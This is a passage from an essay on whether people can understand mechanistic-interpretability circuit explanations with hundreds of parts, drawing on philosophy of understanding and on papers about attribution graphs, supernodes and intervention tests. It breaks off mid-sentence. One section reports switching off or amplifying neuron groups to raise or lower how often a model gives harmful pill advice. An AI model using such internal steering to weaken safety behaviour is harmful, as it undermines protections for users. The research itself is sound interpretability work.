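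If this is right, picturing the whole graph wouldn't help Nora much. Someone who perfectly remembered all 200 nodes and 4,000 edges could be in the same position as the student who memorised the proof. Nora would gain more from a few ideas that let her work out most of the graph, such as a rule that covers a hundred nodes. On Wilkenfeld's view, she wouldn't need a view of the whole, because a person could produce proofs from a few core ideas without being able to see how everything relates.

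Wilkenfeld does accept something close to premise 3. Understanding is a state of someone's mind, so it can't consist of a representation too complicated for that mind. But a representation can be much simpler than the thing it represents. People can understand heat as the random motion of molecules without knowing the theorems of statistical mechanics.

The argument from size would therefore have to show that nobody can compress Nora's graph. Even then, this account treats understanding as a matter of degree. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter has some understanding of why her father is late if she knows that a meeting ran long. His spouse, who has sat through such meetings and can infer much more from the same fact, has a better understanding of why he is late.

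On Michael Strevens's account of explanation, which Wilkenfeld also discusses, Nora may not need all 200 nodes. A good explanation of an event leaves out any part of its causal history that made no difference to whether it happened. In the familiar story, Rasputin survived eating poisoned cakes and drowned after his killers threw him into a river, so the poison doesn't help explain his death. Similarly, many of Nora's nodes may have affected how strongly the model preferred "are" without affecting which word it chose. Perhaps 30 nodes explain why it chose "are", while explaining the exact size of its preference takes nearly all 200.

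Suppose instead that each of the 200 nodes pushes slightly towards "are" and none is necessary. If they all work in the same way, the general statement that enough features of this kind were active could replace them. But Strevens requires explanations to be cohesive, which rules out combining unrelated causes into a claim such as "either the river or the poison killed him". If the 200 nodes work in many unrelated ways, most of the graph has to stay in the explanation, and Nora can't use Strevens's account to answer the argument from size.

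Kelp's account of understanding starts from the ideal, which is to know everything about a phenomenon and to have all that knowledge fully connected. The closer a person comes to this ideal, the better they understand the phenomenon. Kelp thinks many philosophers have made understanding too demanding by starting from a minimum standard instead.

To show why connection matters, Kelp imagines someone who knows four facts:

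- A drop of some substance turned blue litmus paper red.
- Only acids do this.
- The substance was an acid.
- The paper turned red *because* the substance was an acid.

The person heard each of the four facts from a different source in a different language and hasn't yet put them together. They know all four, including the explanation, but understand very little.

Looking up nodes one at a time could leave Nora in the same state. To connect what she knows, she has to base some of her beliefs on others. For example, she could infer that a feature for plural verbs was active from what she knows about the three features feeding it. Each inference involves only a few nodes, so her understanding can grow with each connection, and she never needs to have all 200 in mind.

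Understanding can also grow through facts that aren't part of the explanation. Kelp takes an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote about simulatable models). Galileo asked what would happen if heavy objects fell faster than light ones and someone tied a light object to a heavy one. The light object should hold the heavy one back, yet together they weigh more and should fall faster. The contradiction helps us understand why mass can't affect how fast things fall, even though it doesn't identify what does. Similarly, if Nora finds that the model still chooses "are" no matter which noun comes last, she can rule out one rival explanation without looking at the rest of the graph.

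Kelp thinks that when people say simply that someone "understands", the context sets a task and the person has to know enough to perform it. A pupil may understand the geography of Scotland by the standards of a primary school but not by those of a committee appointing a professor. Nora may know enough to tell a colleague why the model didn't choose "is", but not enough to advise an engineer who wants to delete forty of the features.

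Kelp adds that the person needs only enough knowledge that they would succeed at the task if they also had the necessary skills. This allows for dyslexic students who understand the material but can't do the usual exercises. If reasoning about 200 nodes at once is a skill, someone who had learned and connected the whole graph could understand the behaviour fully, even though no human has that skill. That seems too generous, because it would make the limits of working memory irrelevant.

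### When the computer freezes

Wilkenfeld considers the worry that people who need calculators would turn out not to understand their own results. He answers that they usually understand a good deal without the machine. They know what kind of result to expect, they know the theory well enough to use the machine properly, and they remember earlier results. The astrophysicist Saul Perlmutter understands a certain type of supernova largely through calculations he couldn't repeat unaided. When a scientist's computer freezes, nobody concludes that the scientist has stopped understanding the subject. But someone who knows only which button to press, or whom to ask, understands very little.

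If Nora's computer froze on her first day with the graph, she would be able to say almost nothing about it. After a month, she could probably name the features that matter most, describe roughly how they affect one another and recall which combinations she had tested. Whatever she can still do at that point is the best guide to what she understands. (Some philosophers might credit further understanding to Nora and her computer together, or to her whole team, but the argument from size is about one person.)

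The test is a little harsh, because a doctor who has to look up a dose may still understand how the drug works. Nora can look things up and still understand if she knows what to look for and how to interpret the answer.

### A 17th-century scholar and a car

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* says that people wondering how GPT-4 can talk are like a 17th-century scholar who has no idea how a Toyota Corolla could possibly move. The scholar needs the basic idea of a combustion engine. A list of every plate and cable wouldn't help, and it would be premature to worry about how detailed the list should be. Bushnaq wants the equivalent basic idea for language models, ideally a sketch of a talking program that a person could write without training it.

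The basic idea of an engine can be stated briefly. A piston draws air and fuel into a cylinder and compresses the mixture. A spark ignites it, the hot gas expands and pushes the piston down, and the piston then drives out the exhaust. A crank converts the piston's up-and-down movement into rotation. Neuenschwander (2014) observes in *The Applied Physics of Gasoline Engines, Part 1* that engines have grown more complicated since about 1890, yet a Ferrari V12 still shares much of its basic anatomy with a two-cylinder Fiat from 1899. Someone who grasped the basic idea could predict that either car would stop without a spark.

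One reader replied that Bushnaq had the wrong kind of long explanation in mind. The long version is a record of everything the network computes on all its training data, rather than a list of its weights. For the car, this would be a frame-by-frame description of how every part moves. If the scholar also knew that a spark can jump between two pieces of metal and that petrol ignites and expands, the complete description would eventually convince them that the car can move. The only remaining task would be "fitting the explanation into their head all at once". The reader added that people already have the building blocks for neural networks, which are the arithmetic operations a computer performs.

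The reply draws on research into compact proofs, which Jason Gross discusses in a podcast interview, AXRP's *40* (2025). In *Compact Proofs*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose using compression to measure how well people understand a model. For example, a network that picks the largest of four numbers between 1 and 64 has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Someone who knows nothing about its mechanism can prove how often it is right only by running it on all of them. Knowing how it compares numbers may let them handle thousands of inputs in a single step, which shortens the proof.

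Knowing the building blocks doesn't seem to be enough. Scholars in the 17th century could add and multiply, so with enough paper and several lifetimes they could have worked through a language model's arithmetic and confirmed every word of its output. They would still have been no closer to seeing how arithmetic can produce conversation. Knowing about the spark and the expanding petrol helps more because they are a large part of how an engine works. Nora's building blocks fall in between. Knowing that a feature responds to plural subjects gets her much further towards explaining "are" than knowing that the model multiplied two numbers.

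The complete description also leaves the scholar with the same problem as a reader of an unsurveyable proof, who may be certain of a result without seeing why it holds. For the car, the scholar could solve this problem without holding every frame in mind, because the idea of an engine is enough and omits nearly all the frames.

Language models may or may not run on ideas like this. Another reader of Bushnaq's post guessed that the closest thing to the desired sketch would be disappointing, and that there might instead be something tremendously complex that is illuminating only to someone who fully understands it. If so, Premise 3 is nearly true of language models.

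Other readers suggested starting with the TinyStories models, which are only large enough to write simple children's stories. One expected to find a collection of rough rules, such as which word tends to follow a given pair of words. Another estimated that translating such a model into ordinary code would produce tens or hundreds of megabytes. Even ten megabytes is 250,000 lines at 40 characters a line. That reader thought it would still be fascinating to understand a representative sample, perhaps enough to generate a few particular sentences. Someone who did this would understand how the model produces some of its sentences, even if no simple idea explained the rest.

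### Changing several parts at once

A defender of premise 3 can argue that a mental picture of the whole matters because it helps someone work out what would have happened if things had been different. Understanding why something happened usually includes this ability, as Hills's similar cases illustrate. Without an overview, Nora can work this out when one part of the graph changes, but she may be unable to when several change together.

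Suppose a feature switches on when its input exceeds 0.8, and three distant parts of the graph supply 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Removing any one of them leaves at least 0.9, so the feature stays on. Removing any two leaves at most 0.6, so it switches off. A researcher who removed only one part at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

She could spot the problem by looking at that feature, but only if she knew the three routes met there. She can't test every combination in advance, since 200 nodes form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million sets of three. In one real case, the indirect object identification circuit failed its completeness test when Wang and colleagues removed certain sets of heads from several classes together.

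This is a good reason to want an overview, but Nora can often manage without one. She can start from the nodes that have changed and follow the effects forward, keeping totals on paper. If the changes reach 40 nodes with ten important inputs each, she has about 400 additions to do, which might take an afternoon. De Regt could fairly object that she has calculated the answer without anticipating it, but a person who could picture all 200 nodes would have to do the same sums.

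She also won't be able to work out some combinations, especially where attention makes the effects depend on one another. This limits her understanding but doesn't remove it. A driver can understand that the car stopped because it ran out of petrol without knowing what would happen if the fuel pump, the alternator and two sensors failed together.

### Cells and airliners

Engineers understand why a Boeing 747 flies, though nobody takes in all of its roughly six million parts. Biologists likewise understand why penicillin kills bacteria without taking in everything in a bacterial cell. Penicillin blocks an enzyme that bacteria need to strengthen their cell walls, so the walls give way as the cells grow.

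A defender of premise 3 can reply that the premise concerns explanations, and the explanation about penicillin is only a sentence long. Biologists can take in all of it without taking in all of the cell. Behaviours with long explanations, such as how a bacterium grows and divides, make a better comparison. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a bacterium with only 473 genes, and they couldn't say exactly what 149 of them did. A full account of how this cell lives would have hundreds of interacting parts. Biologists still understand much of it, including how the cell copies its DNA and makes proteins. They know the outline and a few parts in depth, and they look up the rest.

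This leaves the defender with two ways to interpret premise 3. If taking in an explanation as a whole means having every part in mind, then biologists' understanding of cells shows that the premise is false. If it means knowing how the main parts fit together and being able to find out about the others, the premise is plausible, but the limit of about four items no longer shows that Nora can't take in the explanation.

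The bacterium also shows a limit of this kind of understanding, since biologists could explain a great deal about the cell and still fail to predict what several changes would do together. The researchers' first design relied heavily on what biologists already knew, and it didn't produce a living cell. For a later design, they divided the genome into eight segments and shortened each one. Each shortened segment worked when the rest of the genome was intact, but the combination of all eight didn't, partly because some pairs of genes do the same job and the cell can lose either gene but not both.

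Engineers have an easier task because they design airliners so that most failures stay separate. In November 2010 an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst and damaged many systems at once. The crew spent about 50 minutes working through the procedures the aircraft's computer displayed. The captain later said he stopped listing what had failed and asked instead what still worked. The crew landed safely although no one had the whole aircraft in mind, partly because its designers had made it possible to consider one system at a time.

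Trained networks are more like cells, because nobody designed their parts to fail independently. Nora can understand why the model produced "are" in roughly the way a biologist understands a bacterium. Her predictions will be least reliable when several distant parts change together.

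## Shortening an explanation by grouping its parts

Nora's graph may have 200 nodes partly because many of them do nearly the same job. If she could merge those and redraw the graph with eight or ten boxes, she might learn it in an afternoon. The first premise of the argument from size, that some circuit explanations have hundreds of interacting parts, would then no longer apply to the one she was using. Researchers who publish attribution graphs already simplify them this way, so the important question is how much of the explanation the grouping preserves.

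### How features become a supernode

A supernode is a group of nodes that a researcher treats as one because they play a similar role on a particular prompt. For example, three features are active on "Digital" in the 18-layer model's graph for the "National Digital Analytics Group" prompt. They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but Ameisen and colleagues merge them because only the word's first letter matters here and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes.

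Features may be merged because they respond to similar texts, promote the same output, or have similar edges. The researchers look for nodes that activate one another and push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering algorithms, but none could produce all the groups they needed, so they sorted the features by hand, which they admit is "somewhat subjective".

An edge between two supernodes is a weighted average of the edges between their members:

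edge from group S to group T = sum over features in T of (outside share × share of input from S) ÷ sum over features in T of (outside share)

A feature's outside share is the fraction of its input that comes from outside its group. Suppose T has two features. One gets 90% of its input from outside T, including 60% from S. The other gets 10% from outside, including 5% from S, because the first feature supplies the rest. The edge from S to T then has a weight of (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1), or about 0.55. The diagram shows one fairly strong arrow, so a reader can't tell that S hardly affects the second feature directly.

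Much of the later work uses the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A typical supernode diagram has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combines with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, report that the graph for this prompt in Gemma-2 2B has 1,182 features. A diagram made by hand for the website Neuronpedia groups 21 of them into five supernodes. Its completeness score is 0.70, but only 30% of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through those 21 features.

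### What the boxes hide

Supernodes drawn as boxes of the same size can contain very different numbers of features. In the acronym graph, the supernode for putting D first has six features and the one for putting A second has one. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of that single feature, the output barely changed. They had to set it to minus five times its normal value to see a clear effect.

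A label can also make a group seem more unified than it is. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", looked for a feature active on all of them, and found none. A supernode called "say 'during'" would therefore contain different features on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism seen on one prompt also works on others. Some features in a group also respond to things the label doesn't cover. The "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

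Ameisen and colleagues accept that grouping by hand "likely loses information". They call their published accounts "necessarily simplified stories" of what the graphs capture, and the graphs capture only part of what the model does.

A shortened explanation can still be good if it leaves out only what doesn't matter. One way to test this is to check whether it predicts the results of new interventions as well as the full graph does. The interventions have to be new because a researcher could have chosen the groups to fit known results.

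In the invented verb circuit, feature B adds 5 to the preference for "are" on "The keys on the table", and head D subtracts 1.5 because "table" is singular. Someone might merge the two into a supernode called "number of the nouns", which adds 3.5. The short version correctly predicts that switching off the whole supernode will lower the preference from 4 to 0.5. But changing "table" to "tables" makes D add 1.5 instead, which raises the preference to 7. The full circuit predicts this rise, but the short version doesn't because it no longer shows which part responds to which noun.

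Ameisen and colleagues' graph of how Haiku adds 36 and 59 is a real example. Their supernodes form one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The grouped explanation seems to explain this well, because the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give the last digit of 6 + 6, and so an answer of 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such patterns.

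The mistake might come from the grouping or from the full graph, so the test compares the predictions of the grouped and full graphs. If the full graph also predicts 92, merging its nodes did no harm in this case. Full graphs have errors of their own. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the local replacement model and in the original model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers.

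The interventions also have to be demanding tests of the explanation. With attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on the next one is almost certain to match the graph, so a good test should measure effects that pass through several nodes. It should also change some members of a supernode and leave others unchanged, because a shortened explanation is most likely to fail there. Published tests are usually easier. Ameisen and colleagues typically changed whole supernodes at once, checked whether the effects went in the right direction, and reported the layer at which the effect was largest.

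### Letting a language model do the grouping

Sorting the features in one graph by hand takes a researcher one to two hours, according to Patel and colleagues. They automated this with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The model first writes a short description of each feature, based on five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the others in batches of 50, and merges or drops groups that seem redundant or irrelevant. Processing a graph of about 585 features costs around 60 cents.

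Patel and colleagues compared the results with human groupings of 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to the group. It succeeded 67% of the time with the human groups and 93% with the automatic ones, while guessing would give 10%. The automatic groups were much larger, with 26 features each instead of five. When GPT-5 mini sorted only the top 50 features, which made the groups similar in size to the human ones, the score was 81%.

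The method also produced a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas, on 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas. On two of the other three, it missed features for that step that were in the pruned graph, and on the third the pruned graph had none. Suppressing the intermediate supernode generally made the right answer less likely, and doubling the supernode's activity made that answer more likely.

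The results were different for arithmetic. Patel and colleagues ran the method on about 200 addition problems, a task for which earlier work had found separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Of the 1,885 supernodes that GPT-5 mini produced, only 12 had names that referred to a step of the calculation. Most names described the symbols in the problem, such as "plus sign", or numbers in general. A reader could learn from these graphs that the model detected digits and produced a number, but little about how it added.

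Yet the arithmetic groups scored 87% on the test of picking out a member. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores show that a group is coherent, not that it reveals anything about the mechanism. Members could be easy to pick out because they share a feature unrelated to the mechanism.

GPT-5 mini receives only the features' descriptions, not their edges, layers or positions in the prompt, so it is unlikely to distinguish features that sound similar but do different jobs. Its instructions can also exclude relevant features. The instructions for the initial sorting rule out groups based on grammar, such as "say 'is'". This keeps clutter out of the diagrams for questions about capitals, but for "The keys on the table", the features that promote "is" or "are" are among those a reader most needs to know about.

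### Grouping by cause and effect

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, use the connections that Patel and colleagues leave out. ADAG is a program that traces a circuit of neurons, sorts them into groups and labels the groups. For each neuron it computes an input profile, which shows how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity, and an output profile, which shows how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. It then compares every pair of neurons:

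similarity = 2ac ÷ (a + c)

Here a is the similarity of the two input profiles and c is that of the two output profiles, with negative values set to zero. If a is 0.9 and c is 0.1, the result is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Two neurons score highly only if they respond to the same words and have the same effect. If they push the output in opposite directions, they score zero, which would put B and D in separate groups in the verb circuit. With this measure, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects. A standard clustering method put such pairs together about 10% of the time.

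Researchers have to choose how many groups the program forms. For the questions about capitals, Arora and colleagues chose 64, which is still a long explanation, and their diagram for Dallas shows only the groups joined by the 50 strongest edges. But several of the labels led to correct predictions. Llama 3.1 8B, the model they studied, originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When they switched off a group labelled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" instead. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" group reduced "Austin" to 53% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22%. Switching off most of the other groups one at a time had little effect.

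They also studied a prompt that sometimes gets the model to give dangerous advice about taking pills. They formed 20 groups, and the table shows how often the model gave harmful advice in 50 answers when they switched off one group or doubled its activity. Without intervention, the model gave harmful advice 28% of the time.

| Label of the group | Neurons | Switched off | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
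| pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first label fits its group's effect, since switching off a group that redirects the model towards safety should make harmful answers more common, and it did. The other two labels are misleading. Switching off "medication safety deflection", which sounds like much the same thing, stopped the harmful answers altogether, while switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" made them twice as common. Anyone who relied on these two labels to make the model safer would have switched off the wrong group.

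One reason may be that the output profiles cover only the first token of the model's answer, while the harm depends on the whole answer. The labels did well in another test, on the Dallas circuit, in which a language model used them to predict which words a group responds to and which tokens it promotes. Automatic labels were about as good as an expert's for the words (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78) and better for the tokens (0.81 against 0.65). A label can evidently describe a group's profiles well without helping a reader predict what will happen when the group is turned off.

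### Swapping one state for another

Birardi and Paulo infer what a feature does from its behavior on other prompts. A language model writes four or five sentences related to the original, such as "A state in the United States is Texas", and the program records where each feature is most active. On the original prompt about Dallas, one feature was most active on "is", which suggested that it detected that word. On the other sentences it was also active on "the" and "as", but always just before "capital", so the program named it "Say (capital)". Fixed rules assign each feature a role and a name, and features with the same role and name form a supernode. A researcher can look up which rule placed a feature in its supernode, but Birardi and Paulo tuned the rules by hand and haven't measured how much the groups depend on them.

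On the Dallas graph, this produced eight supernodes containing 458 features. The completeness score was 0.83, compared with 0.70 for the five human-made supernodes. The share of influence from prompt to output that passed through the grouped features was 53%, compared with 30% for the human-made grouping.

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model answer "Austin" to a question about another state. They weakened the supernodes for that state and added the ones for Dallas, Texas and Austin. This worked for 40 of the 49 other states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human ones. Randomly chosen features in the same layers never worked, and the most influential features in the graph worked for six states at most, so it matters which features go into a group. The 458 features were hardly more successful than the 21, which suggests that a very short version of the explanation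 contains most of what someone needs for this task.

But the test doesn't show that a reader could have predicted the results. For each state, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of supernodes, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the state as a success if any attempt worked. The best combination varied by state. The method was less reliable on other subjects, succeeding in 78% of swaps between book characters and their authors, 42% between products and the founders of the companies that make them, and 19% between paintings and their painters.

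None of these papers compares predictions from the groups with predictions from the full graph. On the prompts about capitals, the short version at least shows the main steps correctly and identifies features that can change the answer. On addition, the short version failed even though a better short description existed, so the problem was how the method chose its groups.

### Starting with a smaller circuit

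Another way to shorten an explanation is to start with a smaller circuit. ADAG's circuits come from a method for tracing neurons directly, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Many researchers had concluded that neurons were a poor basis for circuits, partly because earlier comparisons used the MLP's output instead of the neurons. Switching to the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better way of estimating each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the right verb form, and removing them destroyed that preference.

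Neurons also belong to the original model, so there is no transcoder error to explain. But 200 neurons are still a lot of parts, and they have many connections. When Arora and colleagues tested the edges among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to recover a little over 80% of the preference. For the Dallas prompt, they found 257 neurons, then chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted those into six groups. The six groups give the same explanation as Anthropic's graph of a different model, which is some evidence that the explanation is right, but they leave out 234 neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

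Neurons may also be harder to group. When Patel and colleagues ran their method on neurons, GPT-5 mini assigned only 22% of them to groups, compared with 60% of transcoder features. On a question about the state containing Burlington, the grouped features included a Vermont supernode, but the grouped neurons did not.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network instead. They trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. For a given size of model, however, removing more weights made the predictions worse, and the researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable in larger models. The results show that a network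 can do some things with a short mechanism, but not that the models people already use have equally short ones.

### Are neural networks already clean?

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, thinks ordinary networks are far easier to read than most researchers have assumed. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are its natural units. Cammarata thinks a neuron starts with one job and grows into related ones, and rejects the usual hypothesis that networks pack unrelated things into one neuron for lack of room. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last uses would think the neuron did two unrelated things.

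Some of the evidence comes from the image model InceptionV1, in which Cammarata and others had found a neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape common to both. Cammarata also retrained the model with an improved design but the same size and data, and found that people could easily interpret 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer, up from almost none.

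Each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B has two "poles" because its activity can be positive or negative. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The new figures are preliminary, and Cammarata says they depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single job.

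According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Hilton's 0.01% doesn't necessarily conflict with Cammarata's 90%, because someone could know what most neurons respond to and still have little idea how they work together.

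The number of neurons in use is also large. Goodfire's companion paper found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer to predict text almost as well as it did with all of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same standard to 23 models. In each of the four families of non-mixture-of-experts models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 38% to 22%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest because it has so many more in total.

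If Cammarata is right, circuit explanations will have clearer parts, and researchers may not need transcoders to find them. That would make the explanations more accurate and each part easier to learn. It wouldn't make them short, so a defender of the argument from size could accept the whole hypothesis.

### Whether a short, accurate explanation exists

All these methods assume that there is a short explanation to find. Hendrycks and Hiscott, in their AI Frontiers essay, doubt that a terabyte-sized model has one that a person could grasp. A counting argument supports their doubt if the explanation has to determine everything the model does. A kilobyte of text is about 8,000 bits, so there are at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ explanations of that length. There are 2 to the power of 8 trillion possible terabyte files, so nearly all of them have no one-kilobyte description that distinguishes them from the rest.

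This doesn't settle the matter, because training doesn't pick a file at random, and a circuit explanation covers only one behaviour. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from particular behaviours. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem long ago. They also compare a model to a driver whose choice between two adjacent parking spaces results from countless small influences, so that no one could state a reason for it.

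Hinton's remark shows that nobody had thought of simple rules, but such rules might still exist. If language models really add numbers using a helix, their method takes only a few lines to describe, but few programmers would have thought of it. Recognising pedestrians is probably different, because people appear in so many positions, clothes and kinds of light that any short rule would have many exceptions.

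Hendrycks and Hiscott worry most about such exceptions. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warns that explaining things encourages people to look for general patterns and so overlook exceptions. They also describe a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, researchers found components that seemed responsible for a task, but when the format of the task changed slightly, those components did worse and the short account of them fit less well.

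Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a more hopeful view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They think that networks contain explanations which researchers can extract. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is roughly the conjecture that people can understand those explanations. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless the conjecture is true, which is a reason to find out whether it is true but isn't evidence for it.

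The two sides disagree less than it seems. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study the weather without following every molecule. This approach only makes sense if short, useful descriptions exist at some level. They deny that researchers will find those descriptions by starting from individual parts.

Weather suggests that grouping the parts in the right way can sometimes produce a shorter explanation. Averaging the velocities of the water molecules in each small region reveals turbulence, but deleting molecules would not. Sorting the same molecules by speed would produce equally tidy groups but show no turbulence. Patel and colleagues' arithmetic graphs are like the molecules sorted by speed. Physicists know to average by region because they already have a theory of how fluids move, whereas researchers who study networks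 usually have to find the groups and the theory together.

The answer is therefore likely to vary between behaviours, and even between questions about the same behaviour. A handful of supernodes may be enough to explain why a model says "Austin", but the five labels in ADAG's table aren't enough to predict whether it will give dangerous advice after a particular change. A researcher would have to look inside the groups for that. Readers can safely use the short version for the questions they know it can answer. The risk of misusing it is greatest for the rare cases Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind, because a researcher who chooses the test interventions may not think to include them.

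## Testing and using a circuit explanation nobody can take in

Some circuit explanations may have no shorter version that keeps everything important. People can still test and use the full version without taking it all in, because a computer can store its parts, use them to predict the result of an experiment, and compare the prediction with what the network does.

### Testing by intervention

Tests of attribution graphs have had mixed results so far. Ameisen and colleagues found that a feature's influence in the graph predicted fairly well how switching the feature off affected later features (the correlation of 0.72 mentioned earlier). Influence also predicted effects on the output better than the feature's activity or its direct edge to the output did.

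When the same change was made in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so the predicted and actual effects pointed about 37 degrees apart. The squared error was about 0.4 of the squared size of the actual effect, roughly what a prediction of the right size but off by that angle would give.

The errors compounded over later layers. The predicted direction got gradually worse, while the predicted size could become wildly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local replacement model freezes the factors that rescale the vectors, whereas in the original model those factors adjust to a change. A graph is therefore most reliable for predicting the immediate effects of a change. But people often want to know how a change in an early layer affects the answer, which it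 can only do through all the layers in between.

### From single edges to the whole graph

Testing the edges one at a time would not show that the whole graph is right. Suppose a graph has 15,000 edges and each has a 99.9% chance of being correct, independently of the others. On average, 15 edges will be wrong, and the chance that all of them are right is about one in three million.

A researcher can estimate how much of a graph is wrong by testing a random sample of its edges. If 300 randomly chosen edges all pass, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the edges are wrong, though in a graph of 15,000 edges that still allows up to 150 errors. It would be better to test the graph's predictions directly, by having a computer choose a random set of features to switch off, predict the result from the graph and check it. If 3,000 such predictions in a row were correct, the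 researcher could be 95% confident that the graph fails less than 0.1% of the time.

That figure would apply only to prompts and interventions chosen in the same way. In the indirect object identification circuit, removing random sets of heads revealed little, and Wang and colleagues found the large gap only by searching for it. Random tests may be enough for learning how a model usually behaves, but not for someone worried about attackers, who will search for failures.

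The transcoder has the same weakness. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even if it reproduced the model's activity perfectly on its training data, it might have learned a different function that would give wrong results on unfamiliar text.

### When several explanations pass the same tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that an explanation that passes every test is the only one that does. They used networks small enough to list all the candidate explanations, and trained them on simple logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their example network for XOR has two hidden layers of three neurons each. It has 18 connections, so there are only 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to choose which ones to keep.

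Researchers tried the two main ways of finding an explanation. One is to look for a circuit that gives the same outputs as the network and then work out what its parts do. With this method, they found many different circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly, and several ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

For instance, suppose one neuron is active only when the first input alone is 1, another is active only when the second input alone is 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is active. Someone could describe the last step as "at least one neuron is active" or as "exactly one neuron is active". Both descriptions fit all four possible inputs, because the two neurons are never active together.

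In this invented case, a researcher could settle the question by forcing both neurons on. Interventions like this are central to the other approach, which starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for places in the network that behave like its steps. To test a match, the researcher changes a step in the algorithm and the corresponding activity in the network, then checks whether the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms for XOR, and each got a perfect score in several different places in the network.

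Explanations can be compatible if they answer different questions or describe a network at different levels. Méloux and colleagues ruled out both possibilities by fixing the behaviour to explain and the kind of simplification allowed. The remaining explanations are incompatible because they give different steps from input to output, or different locations in the network for those steps.

Nobody can list all the candidate explanations for a language model, so researchers don't know how many rivals a published circuit has. This matters little to someone who only wants to predict or change the model's behaviour, provided the rivals agree about the cases of interest. Méloux and colleagues consider this pragmatic view reasonable, but also discuss stricter criteria for people who think understanding requires a single explanation. The problem is unrelated to size, since a reader could easily take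 in either algorithm for XOR as a whole, as premise 3 of the argument from size requires, and still not know whether it is the right account of the network.

### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

Choosing the smallest circuit that passes would narrow the field and give readers less to take in. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, prove that finding it is intractable in general. They consider two questions about a network made of MLP layers:

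- Is there a circuit with at most u neurons that gives the same output as the network on one particular input?
- Is there a circuit with at most u neurons that gives the same output on every input?

Both questions are NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no method can answer either question for every network in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

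One of the proofs uses a well-known hard problem: given a list of who knows whom, is there a group of k people who all know each other? Adolfi and colleagues show how to turn any such list into a network with one neuron for each person, one for each acquaintance and two more. The network has a sufficient circuit of

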